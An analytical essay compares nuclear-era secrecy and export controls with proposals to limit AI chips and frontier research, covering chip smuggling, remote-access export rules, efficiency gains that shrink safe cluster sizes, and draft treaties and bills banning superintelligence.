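Uranium mining was never as concentrated as chipmaking is now. More than a dozen countries mine uranium, and Groves could not buy up enough ore to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. Scher and colleagues report that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Probably only two or three factories can make the generation of chips that most AI chips belong to. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate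 the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore record almost every new AI chip before its first sale.

China is the main exception. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping American export controls, generously assumes that the Chinese company Huawei makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, and four million in 2027. Even then, it forecasts that the total computing power of Huawei's chips would fall from 5 per cent of Nvidia's to 2 per cent. But five times as many chips would still let Chinese developers train much larger models, whatever Nvidia sells elsewhere.

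Chips also go out of date. Scher and colleagues put their working life at only a few years, so a country that can no longer buy them will fall behind even if nobody takes further action. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so stolen plutonium remains dangerous for thousands of years.

The number of chips is harder to manage. A correction of about one million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) amounted to 5 per cent of the world total, which implies a total of around 20 million at the time. Divided into groups of sixteen, these would make more than a million clusters, each small enough to be exempt under the draft treaty. The IAEA monitors more than 200,000 significant quantities of nuclear material, but most of it is plutonium in used reactor fuel. The fuel comes in heavy assemblies that inspectors can count and that would give a thief a fatal dose of radiation.

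### Hidden clusters and smuggled chips

Large data centres are easy to find because they need their own power lines and cooling plants, and companies usually announce them. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could easily locate a site with 100,000 chips and could probably locate one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect anything below 100 to be very hard to find. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car.

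Small amounts of nuclear material can leave traces that a chip in a box does not. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories can identify single particles of enriched uranium on the cloths. This is how the IAEA learned in 2003 that Iran had not told it everything about its centrifuges.

Smugglers have brought many restricted chips into China despite US export controls. CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for chips that the United States had barred from export. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, although CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which has better evidence, estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third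 of the country's computing power. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these. The rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling, so the upper part of the range is much less certain.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion and that it was implausible anyway, because servers full of his chips are so large and heavy. In August 2026 Taiwanese authorities charged a group that included an Nvidia employee with smuggling such servers into China by forklift and shipping container. *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, a *New York Times* investigation reprinted in The Business Times, describes the case. It also cites shipping records for more than $800 million of equipment that went to Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, in the eight months after Nvidia says it had blocked sales to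 it. Those records do not prove that the equipment reached China, but they suggest that the world's main chip supplier had little control over where its products went. Only about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees worked on export compliance.

Nuclear smuggling has been tiny compared with chip smuggling. The largest seizures of highly enriched uranium confirmed by governments, in St Petersburg and Prague in 1994, were just under three kilograms each, about a tenth of a significant quantity. Some smuggling may have gone undetected, but no known case involved nearly enough material for a bomb. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers brought in enough chips for six clusters of 100,000 H100s each.

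Those chips are still only about 3 per cent of the world's stock. A government that wants to limit a rival's total computing power may be able to tolerate that loss, but one that wants to prevent a single forbidden training run cannot, since one cluster is enough to carry it out.

The US government also allows some chip exports to China. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips. The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the change could allow exports of up to a million chips, more than Epoch AI's median estimate of all the chips smuggled before then.

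### Peaceful and forbidden uses

Klyman and Piliero think nuclear control is easier because peaceful and military uses separate at identifiable steps. A power station can run without anyone enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from used fuel. They overstate this when they write that neither process has a peaceful purpose, since France extracts plutonium to make reactor fuel and some research reactors burn highly enriched uranium. But the uranium used in most power reactors is still measurably different from the uranium used in weapons, with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235 compared with about 90 per cent normally used in weapons.

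Chips don't come in grades as enriched uranium does, because the same chips can run a chatbot and train its successor. The closest equivalent to an enrichment limit would be a limit on the speed of the connections between chips. With the methods of 2025, training a large model required chips to exchange far more data than running one did. Inspectors could therefore require slow connections, which Scher and colleagues say would in effect confine the chips to running existing models.

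Unlike the properties of uranium, this limit could change with better software. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with ten billion weights on machines on three continents, connected by ordinary internet links. By the usual rule of thumb, the run took about 6 × 10²² operations, which is small by frontier standards but above the 10²² operations at which the draft treaty requires approval. Scher and colleagues would forbid research on decentralised training for this reason.

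Inspectors could also rerun a sample of an operator's declared calculations, or rely on monitoring devices built into the chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that devices able to withstand covert tampering by a government would take two to five years to develop. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, an essay in AI Frontiers, proposes putting inspectors inside data centres and laboratories, as governments do at nuclear power plants. It compares hiding a training run from them to getting a plane off a runway without the air-traffic controller noticing, which is a fair comparison for ten thousand chips in a declared building but not for sixteen in an office.

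### Renting chips from abroad

A customer can rent chips in another country and get the results back as a file. The closest nuclear equivalent is enrichment as a service, in which a power company pays a foreign plant to enrich its uranium. But the uranium comes back across a border in steel cylinders that inspectors can weigh.

Chinese companies rented computing power abroad after American rules barred them from buying the best chips. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the largest importers of advanced chips, and data centres there served customers in China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A 2023 rule forbade exports to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but it did not make clear whether renting counted. The Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that selling computing capacity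 fell outside its rules because the seller shipped nothing to the customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 deals with renting directly. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 15,824 units. The threshold is therefore about 750 H100s, the figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) takes from TechCrunch.

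The companies in question have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or one of 22 countries that include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A Chinese firm therefore cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. The bureau also adds together sites that share workloads, so a data centre cannot avoid the rule by dividing the work among several buildings. The rule can also apply to chips already abroad if their operator later takes on such customers (National Law Review, 2026). Operators who already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence (Dechert, *New AI Export Controls*, 2026). The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content to users, provided the exporter reports the arrangement.

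The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use. American companies building there are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports.

It is unclear whether the bureau has the power to do all this. WilmerHale points out that the bureau asked Congress for a law covering remote access and Congress did not pass one. The bureau also claims that its 2023 rule already covered some rentals, which will surprise companies that relied on its earlier advice.

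A Chinese company could still train a strong model on rented chips without passing the threshold. In a year, 750 H100s running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed perform a little under 10²⁵ operations. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model at the end of 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the same chips could repeat that run in about four months. The rule may keep Chinese developers from training frontier models on rented chips, but it does not keep them from training models comparable to those near the frontier two years earlier.

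### The finished product

Each additional nuclear weapon requires several kilograms of plutonium or uranium, but a company that has trained a model can copy it for the price of a hard drive. Klyman and Piliero add that people can cheaply remove a model's safeguards once they have its weights.

Chip controls have to work before a model is trained, because they cannot make published weights secret again. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. For those whose weights are public, their draft would only forbid further training with more than 10²³ operations, about half a year's work for sixteen H100s, and would not try to recall them. A shortage of chips can still limit who runs the largest models and how many copies they run.

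### A requirement that keeps falling

The amount of material in a bomb depends mostly on physics. A chain reaction dies out when too many neutrons escape through the surface of the metal before they hit another nucleus. A designer can reduce the amount needed by surrounding the metal with something that reflects neutrons back, or by compressing it with explosives. Doubling the density cuts the mass needed to about a quarter, but metal is very hard to compress. In the 1990s Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that skilled designers needed far less than the IAEA's "significant quantity" and that the agency should cut its figures to about an eighth, but the agency kept them. Even if Cochran and Paine were right, their lower figures reflected fifty years of progress in bomb design.

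The compute needed for a given ability falls by the same factor in about two years. Scher and colleagues take their threefold yearly gain from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which compared how much compute language models from 2012 to 2023 needed to predict text equally well.

A small cluster shows what this does to a chip limit. Sixteen H100s that run for a year at 40 per cent of their maximum speed perform

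16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 2 × 10²³ operations.

Suppose that training a model with a dangerous ability takes 10²⁵ operations today, fifty times as many as the sixteen chips can perform. If better methods divide the number of operations needed by *g* each year, the chips could train such a model after log 50 ÷ log *g* years. The draft treaty's limits of 10²⁴ and 10²² operations are two other reference points.

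| Yearly efficiency gain | Years until the cost falls to 10²⁴ (the ban no longer applies) | Years until it falls to 2 × 10²³ (sixteen H100s need one year) | Years until it falls to 10²² (nobody needs approval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 2.1 | 3.6 | 6.3 |
| Sixfold | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| Sixteenfold | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.5 |

The threefold rate has the best support, but it is uncertain. Ho and colleagues gave a range of five to fourteen months for the halving time, which corresponds to yearly gains of about 1.8 to 5.3 times. At the slow end, the sixteen chips would take more than six years to catch up. A sixfold gain lies just above the range. A sixteenfold gain would mean halving the required computing every three months, and is best used to test how the limits would hold up if progress became much faster. Text prediction may also be a poor guide to how quickly computing requirements fall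 for a particular ability, such as breaking into computers.

The result also depends on how well the owner uses the chips. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips run at 50 per cent of maximum speed and use 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast on an H100. Sixteen chips would then perform 10²² operations in a week and 10²⁴ in two years. After 2.7 years at the threefold rate, a year of computing on them would be enough to reach the ability in the example.

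A treaty organisation could respond by lowering its limits, and the draft lets its technical head lower them immediately for thirty days. But if the gain is threefold each year, the largest unmonitored cluster would have to shrink from sixteen chips to five after one year and to fewer than two after two years. Inspectors who already doubt they could find a hundred chips would then have to look for single ones. The IAEA has never had to change its significant quantities for such a reason.

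Two studies from 2025 give some reason to think that small clusters will catch up more slowly than the table suggests. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues re-examined an estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They tested the main innovations on small models, added estimates for others from the literature, and could account for a gain of less than 100 times. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, whose advantage over the older design grows with compute. A group with few chips would therefore have benefited much less than the estimate implies.

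In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four leading laboratories between 2014 and 2024 to study whether developers need large amounts of compute to discover better methods. One version of their model implied that researchers' effort can replace compute. Another, which allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, implied that progress needs both. The question remains unsettled. If progress does need both, a worldwide limit on chips would also slow the discovery of efficient methods, and every figure in the table would rise.

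An export control offers less of this protection than a worldwide limit, because American companies keep their chips and continue to find better methods. Small developers can then use whatever those companies publish and learn from the larger models through distillation.

### Which information would still need protection

A chip limit removes much of the reason for keeping ordinary research secret. Someone who owned sixteen H100s and had complete instructions for a training run of 10²⁷ operations would need about 5,000 years to carry it out. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment similarly had a bomb design but no plutonium. A government that trusted its control of chips could leave textbooks, university courses and most published papers unrestricted. It could also let researchers describe how frontier models work, as long as the description did not greatly reduce the computation needed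 to train them.

Model weights would need more protection under chip controls. If few organisations can train a powerful model, a stolen copy becomes more valuable, and the thief does not need the restricted chips to train one.

Chipmaking would need secrecy too, for the same reason centrifuge designs did. Plans for ASML's machines could eventually help China make its own advanced chips. ASML and TSMC already guard their methods from competitors, so this secrecy would require little extra effort. Scher and colleagues would go further and stop research on better AI chips.

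Methods that greatly reduce the compute needed for training are the hardest case. Publishing them weakens a chip limit more than any other kind of publication, but they are also among the most useful results in the field, because they let universities and small companies do work that only rich companies could afford. A government could restrict them, as the draft treaty does, and accept that this would also block much useful work. Or it could leave them open and treat the chip limit as a temporary measure, which in the example would prevent small clusters from gaining the ability for a few years.

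Chip controls also require companies to disclose more. An inspector needs to know where the chips are, who rents them and what they are calculating. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States cannot enforce its existing rules, or know how China uses its computing power, unless suppliers identify their customers. The November rule moves towards this by presuming that an exporter knows of a violation if a foreign data centre will not give enough information about its customers. The same month, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use.

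## Can machine learning be separated from statistics and ordinary software?

A government that restricted research to protect a chip limit would have to define that research in writing. The definition would need to cover a method that makes frontier models much cheaper to train, but exclude the statistics that hospitals, banks and laboratories use every day. This is difficult because both rely on the same calculations.

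### The shared mathematics

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will return within a month of going home. A standard tool for this is logistic regression, which statisticians have used since the 1950s. The hospital's software multiplies each fact about a patient (*x*), such as age or number of earlier admissions, by a weight (*w*) and adds up the results. It then converts this score into a probability, *p*:

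score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

To find good weights, the software starts with arbitrary ones and compares its predictions with what happened to past patients. If *y* is 1 for a patient who came back and 0 for one who did not, each weight changes by

change in *w* = η × (*y* − *p*) × *x*

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Say the model gave a 30 per cent chance of return to a patient with two earlier admissions, and the patient did return. With η at 0.1, the weight on earlier admissions rises by 0.1 × 0.7 × 2 = 0.14. This procedure is called gradient descent, and the French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy described it in 1847.

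Engineers train language models by gradient descent too. The last step of a language model is a logistic regression, with tens of thousands of possible next tokens in place of the hospital's two outcomes. The main difference is that the hospital takes its *x* values from patients' records, while a language model uses dozens of earlier layers to calculate them from the text. The weights in those layers also change during training. Both programs do most of their arithmetic by matrix multiplication, which multiplies and adds whole tables of numbers at once. Chipmakers design AI chips to do this quickly, but weather forecasts and computer graphics also depend on it.

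No obvious line divides the two models. The hospital could add one layer to its model, then ten, and each version would still be a reasonable way to predict readmissions. In practice the clearest difference is the amount of computation. With 20 facts about each of 100,000 patients and a thousand passes through the records, the hospital's model takes about 10¹⁰ operations to train, which a laptop can do in seconds. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets its monitoring threshold at 10²² operations, almost a trillion times as many.

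Estimates of how much science uses machine learning also depend on what counts as use. In 2023 the journal *Nature* searched a large database of research papers and found that about 8 per cent mentioned AI or machine-learning terms in their titles or abstracts. Such a search includes papers that only discuss the subject and misses those that use it without saying so there. In January 2026 Qianyue Hao and colleagues published a narrower count in the same journal. They used a language model to identify papers in six natural sciences that used AI as a tool, and found about 311,000 among 41.3 million published since 1980. That is less than 1 per cent, although use has grown quickly in recent years. Even this lower count far exceeds the number of papers the NSA's reviewers faced around 1980, when cryptographers published fewer than 100 a year.

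### Laser fusion and number theory

The boundaries of nuclear secrecy were also hard to draw. In laser fusion, researchers aim powerful lasers at a tiny pellet of heavy hydrogen. The surface blasts outwards, which compresses the rest until its atoms fuse and release energy. Supporters hoped to build power stations this way. But a hydrogen bomb also compresses fusion fuel until it ignites, so the physics of the pellet resembled the physics of the weapon. The similarity was closest when the lasers heated a small metal container around the pellet, and X-rays from the container compressed the pellet.

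Physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory had been studying laser fusion in secret since about 1960 when a private company, KMS Industries of Ann Arbor, Michigan, applied for patents on it in 1969. The historian Alex Wellerstein tells the story in *Restricted Data* (2021). Keith Brueckner, the physicist behind the applications, had also advised the Atomic Energy Commission, so the Commission could not easily tell his ideas from its secrets. It treated the work as restricted data and did not agree until 1971 that the company could continue, at the company's expense and under security rules. In 1974 KMS became the first to report fusion from a laser-compressed pellet.

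The Commission released the basic principle in 1972 but kept the X-ray version secret. Livermore scientists described the principle in *Nature* that September. In 1976 the Soviet physicist Leonid Rudakov described a related method to American audiences, and officials told his listeners not to repeat what he had said. Researchers in Japan and West Germany later published their own work on X-ray targets while Americans with clearances had to avoid the subject. The Department of Energy declassified most of the subject in December 1993. In December 2022 Livermore used an X-ray target in the first experiment to get more energy from fusion than the lasers had delivered.

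The secrecy delayed a company, kept weapons scientists from discussing their results with colleagues abroad, and limited what university researchers could learn from them. It probably did not deprive the world of a source of electricity, since three decades of much more open research have not produced a working power station. But the field was small, and a rule covering everything that resembles frontier AI research would affect far more people, because the hospital's model resembles it too.

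The government did not try to make number theory, the study of whole numbers, secret even after it became useful for breaking codes. In 1940 the British mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had found a warlike use for it. But the public-key method that MIT researchers devised in 1977 relied on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors, so anyone who found a faster way to factor numbers was also helping to break codes. The export rules on munitions exempted general mathematical principles commonly taught in schools and universities. Mathematicians openly published much faster factoring methods, and in 1994 about 600 volunteers used one to break a 129-digit challenge that *Scientific American* had printed in 1977.

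The government probably came closest in 1980, when the National Science Foundation told Leonard Adleman, one of the three MIT inventors, that it would not fund part of his research because the NSA wanted to fund it instead. Adleman feared that NSA funding would lead to secrecy and objected publicly. The foundation ended up funding the work itself.

Number theory stayed largely unrestricted because the export rules covered what a product did, not the mathematics inside it. Daniel Bernstein's program Snuffle exposed a weakness in that approach. The rules controlled encryption software but not hash functions, which turn a file into a short fingerprint so that people can detect tampering. Snuffle used a short piece of code to turn a hash function into an encryption system. An exporter could ship the hash function, which was the difficult part, without restriction, and a customer abroad needed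 only a few more lines to make the product that the rules forbade.

### How current proposals draw the line

Scher and colleagues define AI as a computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning, learning or action. They admit that this definition may be too broad and should not apply to spellcheckers or image recognition. But they worry that a treaty that named only machine learning would encourage researchers to pursue superintelligence by other methods.

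The draft relies mainly on narrower rules, which restrict research on better chips, on training outside monitored sites, and on methods that would make general-purpose systems much more capable or much cheaper to train. It permits and encourages research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery. A Research Controls division would sort restricted work into controlled projects, which it could review, and prohibited ones, which nobody could fund, teach or publish.

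The draft is less clear about how large an improvement has to be to be restricted. The article covers methods that would "significantly" raise capabilities or "dramatically" cut computation, but in their commentary, Scher and colleagues write that the ban would need to include "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train". Such a ban would cover much of the ordinary work in university machine-learning departments. They expect the restrictions to do negligible harm outside AI but accept that the restrictions may have to be fairly broad within it.

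The difference affects how many people inspectors would have to watch. The draft suggests interviewing researchers, tracking where they work, and placing American and Chinese auditors in organisations whose projects are hard to tell from restricted ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier development. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. Inspectors could plausibly keep track of the smaller groups, but the job would be much larger if the division also had to follow everyone who might improve an optimiser.

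The draft also lists permitted training techniques. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²² operations may use only these techniques, and American and Chinese inspectors must check the code and approve the run in writing. The treaty's technical body can grant exceptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work it considers safe, even above the 10²⁴ limit.

The British bill defines superintelligence by what it could do. The campaign group ControlAI wrote the original draft with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the bill in September 2026, and Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes a definition almost identical to the one in the group's draft. It covers an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise, subvert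 or get round the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. ControlAI's head, Andrea Miotti, writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the aim is "not about AI in general".

No hospital's risk model comes close to this definition. The trouble is that officials cannot test a system against it until someone has built the system. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* therefore also restricts "precursors", which include computing power, skills such as attacking computer networks and manipulating people, and the use of AI to automate AI research. This is where ordinary work could come within the law:

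- The draft counts as an AI system anything that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify, which could include a spam filter.
- It presumes a substantial risk if someone's activities are "materially connected" with a material improvement in a precursor skill. A general improvement in training could raise a model's hacking ability along with everything else.
- It defines automated AI research to include AI systems that design, train or optimise other AI systems without a person approving each stage. Many companies already use software that tries out hundreds of model designs and picks the best, including for medical predictions.
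- A person accused of intentionally helping to develop superintelligence could not argue that the work was an adjunct to research for another purpose.

The draft does contain safeguards. Prosecutors would have to prove intention or recklessness, and defendants could defend themselves by showing that they could not reasonably have known and had taken all reasonable steps. Ministers would have to explain why their precautions went no further than necessary, and regulations could define automated research more narrowly. But the maximum penalty for the main offences is life in prison, so a cautious university lawyer might advise against a project long before a court found it illegal. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the bill was unlikely to get much further than its second reading, scheduled for 13 November.

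In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill the same month that combines a definition by ability with one by scale. An early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some people would say that existing models already match humans in that sense. The sponsors changed the wording before the bill was ready. According to their release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the ban covers AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains or has the ability to destroy or disempower humanity.

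The bill would also pause work on "advanced" systems, generally those trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, until a new federal department set safety rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system during the pause. The department's secretary would adjust the threshold each year. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the bill has little chance of passing a Republican-controlled Congress.

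### Five projects and three rules

These proposals combine several ways of deciding what to restrict, which are easier to assess separately. Suppose a government wants to stop general-purpose models from becoming more capable or cheaper to train. It could restrict all research on machine learning (a subject rule), any project that trains a model using more than 10²⁴ operations (a scale rule), or research meant to improve general-purpose models (a purpose rule).

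*The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) defines AI in a way that a rule restricting a whole subject might use. The definition includes any system that can learn from experience and improve when exposed to data, as well as "a set of techniques, including machine learning". Such a broad definition would do little damage until a law used it to prohibit something.

Five projects, each with a real example, show how the rules differ:

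- A new optimiser, the formula that turns a model's errors into changes in its weights. Keller Jordan and others developed one called Muon in 2024, partly in a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The model they started from took less than 10¹⁹ operations to train.
- A faster attention algorithm. Attention is the step in which a transformer compares each token with the others. In 2022 Tri Dao and colleagues at Stanford published FlashAttention, which gets the same result while moving less data around the chip.
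- A protein model. In 2024 the American company EvolutionaryScale announced ESM3, which can propose new proteins. The largest version took slightly more than 10²⁴ operations to train.
- A study of a model's internals. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic published a detailed study of "induction heads", parts of a language model that notice an earlier pattern in a text and continue it.
- A cheaper training recipe. In 2024 researchers at Hugging Face filtered web pages by educational value, using a regression to score each page. Models trained on the filtered pages did as well on a test of general knowledge as models trained on about ten times as much text from older collections.

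The optimiser, the attention algorithm and the recipe matter most for the government's aim. The protein model has little to do with general-purpose AI, and people usually study a model's internals to understand it or make it safer.

| Project | Subject rule | Scale rule | Purpose rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| New optimiser | Caught | Missed | Unclear |
| Faster attention | Probably caught | Missed | Unclear |
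| Protein model | Caught wrongly | Caught wrongly | Spared |
| Study of internals | Caught wrongly | Spared | Spared |
| Cheaper recipe | Caught | Missed | Caught |

The subject rule stops the most relevant work, but it also stops the protein model, the study of internals and the hospital's regression. It might still miss FlashAttention, because that work is largely about how a chip uses its memory and its inventors could have described it as ordinary software engineering.

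At 10²⁴ operations, the scale rule catches only the protein model, ESM3, which is the wrong target. An exception for medical technology like the one in the draft treaty could fix that, and the American bill's threshold of 10²⁵ would spare ESM3 anyway. Even a limit a hundred times lower would miss the contest that produced Muon. Counting operations also fails to capture the benefit of FlashAttention, which performs slightly more arithmetic than the usual method but finishes sooner. It would let a small cluster do more training in a year without lowering the number of operations a model requires.

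The purpose rule gives the best results in the table, but only if officials can tell what a project is for. The purpose of an optimiser is hard to judge because optimisers work on almost any model. Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced Adam in 2014 and tested it on logistic regression and small neural networks. It later became the usual optimiser for large language models. If an official had asked about its purpose in 2014, Kingma and Ba could have answered honestly without mentioning frontier AI.

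Judging a project by its likely effects would not solve the problem, since nobody in 2014 knew what the Adam optimizer would lead to. Research on the internals of models raises the same difficulty. Later in 2022, Daniel Fu and colleagues used tests based on induction heads to design H3, an alternative to the transformer that handles long texts with less computation. A strict official might have stopped the study of induction heads because it could lead to such designs, and its value for safety would have been lost.

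A purpose rule can also fail to cover other dangers. ESM3 counts as a specific application, but a protein model might help someone design a toxin. EvolutionaryScale left certain viral and toxin sequences out of the training data for the version it released openly. A government worried about biological weapons would want a rule for that risk, even if the model could do little outside biology.

### What a scale rule leaves open

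Supporters of a scale rule can reply that it need not cover research. It can leave Muon itself unregulated and still stop a company from using Muon to train a forbidden model. Statisticians, university departments and most businesses would never come near the limit. Scher and colleagues count at most 100 models that had passed 10²⁴ operations by the middle of 2025. Officials can also apply the rule before training starts, without guessing what someone intends or what a model will be able to do.

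This is a strong reply, but a scale rule can still affect small users if it covers changes to existing models. In 2024 Meta released a version of its open-weight model Llama 3.1 that took almost 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train. A hospital might adapt it to summarise medical notes using a tiny fraction of that computation. Under the pause in the American bill, as The Standard describes it, the hospital would have to wait because the original model was over the threshold. The draft treaty avoids most of this problem by measuring the extra training separately and allowing up to 10²³ operations, although it would require monitoring above 10²².

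The threshold is also partly arbitrary. According to Congress Docket's summary, an earlier Senate bill, S. 2938, set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the threshold for the draft treaty's ban.

A more serious problem is that small experiments can improve large models. In 2025 Moonshot AI used a modified form of the Muon optimiser to train Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. The model uses 32 billion of its weights for each token, so the usual rule of thumb gives about 3 × 10²⁴ operations for training. Moonshot's earlier tests suggested that Muon needed about half as much training compute as the standard optimiser. A method developed at a scale far below any proposed threshold had therefore reduced the compute needed to train a near-frontier model. Under a scale rule, the same method would let developers build more capable models without passing the threshold.

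Not every discovery made in small experiments works in larger models. Moonshot found that Muon could make some attention scores in a large model grow out of control, and had to add a correction. Someone who could run only small experiments might never have seen the problem. A limit on large training runs would therefore slow some of the research that makes training cheaper, as well as the training itself.

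The list of permitted techniques in the draft treaty would close part of the remaining gap. Officials would only need to decide whether a developer could use Muon in a run above 10²² operations, not whether it was harmless mathematics when its inventors published it. The export rules treated number theory in a similar way, and this approach would not affect most statisticians. But it would work only on runs that inspectors knew about. A developer with a hidden cluster could still learn techniques from published papers, which is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict the research too.

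## What changes when the leading work is done in companies

Most of the research a restriction would cover takes place inside companies, which already decide what to publish and what to keep secret. Neither precedent was like this. The firms in the Manhattan Project were contractors working in government-owned plants. DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors in Washington State for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. It had no product to sell from this work, so secrecy did little harm to its business.

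Open cryptography developed largely in universities, where researchers make their careers by publishing. IBM was the main exception. In the 1970s it designed the cipher that became the American standard for civilian data, and by 1974 its team knew a powerful way to attack such ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. The team made the cipher resistant to the attack and, after talks with the NSA, kept the method secret, although no secrecy order required this. It stayed unpublished for about sixteen years, until two Israeli academics, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published it in 1990. Don Coppersmith of IBM confirmed four years later that the team had known about the attack and kept it quiet.

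### What companies already keep to themselves

Until 2014 universities released most of the significant machine-learning models, according to the 2023 edition of Stanford University's *AI Index Report*. The 2025 edition put industry's share of notable models at almost 90 per cent in 2024, up from 60 per cent a year earlier, and the 2026 edition put it above 90 per cent for 2025. These counts depend on Epoch AI's judgement of which models are notable, and they measure finished models, not ideas. Universities still produced more of the hundred most cited AI papers than companies did, but they can't afford to train frontier models.

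Companies used to publish a great deal. Google's researchers described the transformer in full in 2017, and OpenAI disclosed the size of GPT-3 and the mixture of its training data in 2020. But when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it left out the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing competition as well as safety. The *Washington Post* reported that in February 2023 Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, told his staff to hold back papers until the company had turned the work into products. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun to delay strategically important papers on generative AI by six months. By comparison, the National Science Foundation's cryptography grant of the early 1980s allowed a delay of only sixty days.

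Researchers at Stanford and other universities score AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main models. In their *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The researchers changed some questions and added several companies between the two editions, so these changes may explain part of the fall.

Criminal law already protects company secrets. Under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, stealing a trade secret carries up to ten years in prison, the same maximum as the lesser penalty for disclosing restricted data under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Stealing one to benefit a foreign government carries up to fifteen years. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of both offences for copying thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and data centres.

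An estimate of how much a secrecy rule would harm open science therefore has to start from what laboratories publish today. A comparison with full openness would overstate the loss by including methods that the leading laboratories already keep secret. OpenAI, for example, was not going to publish its method for training o1, so a ban on publishing better training methods would have taken very little from outside researchers in that case. They would lose far more if the ban stopped a university group from publishing, or a company that does publish, such as Meta, which released the logbook of its training run.

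The benefit of a rule has to be measured against what companies already do. If they already hide a method, a law requiring them to hide it adds protection only to the extent that it makes their secrecy stricter.

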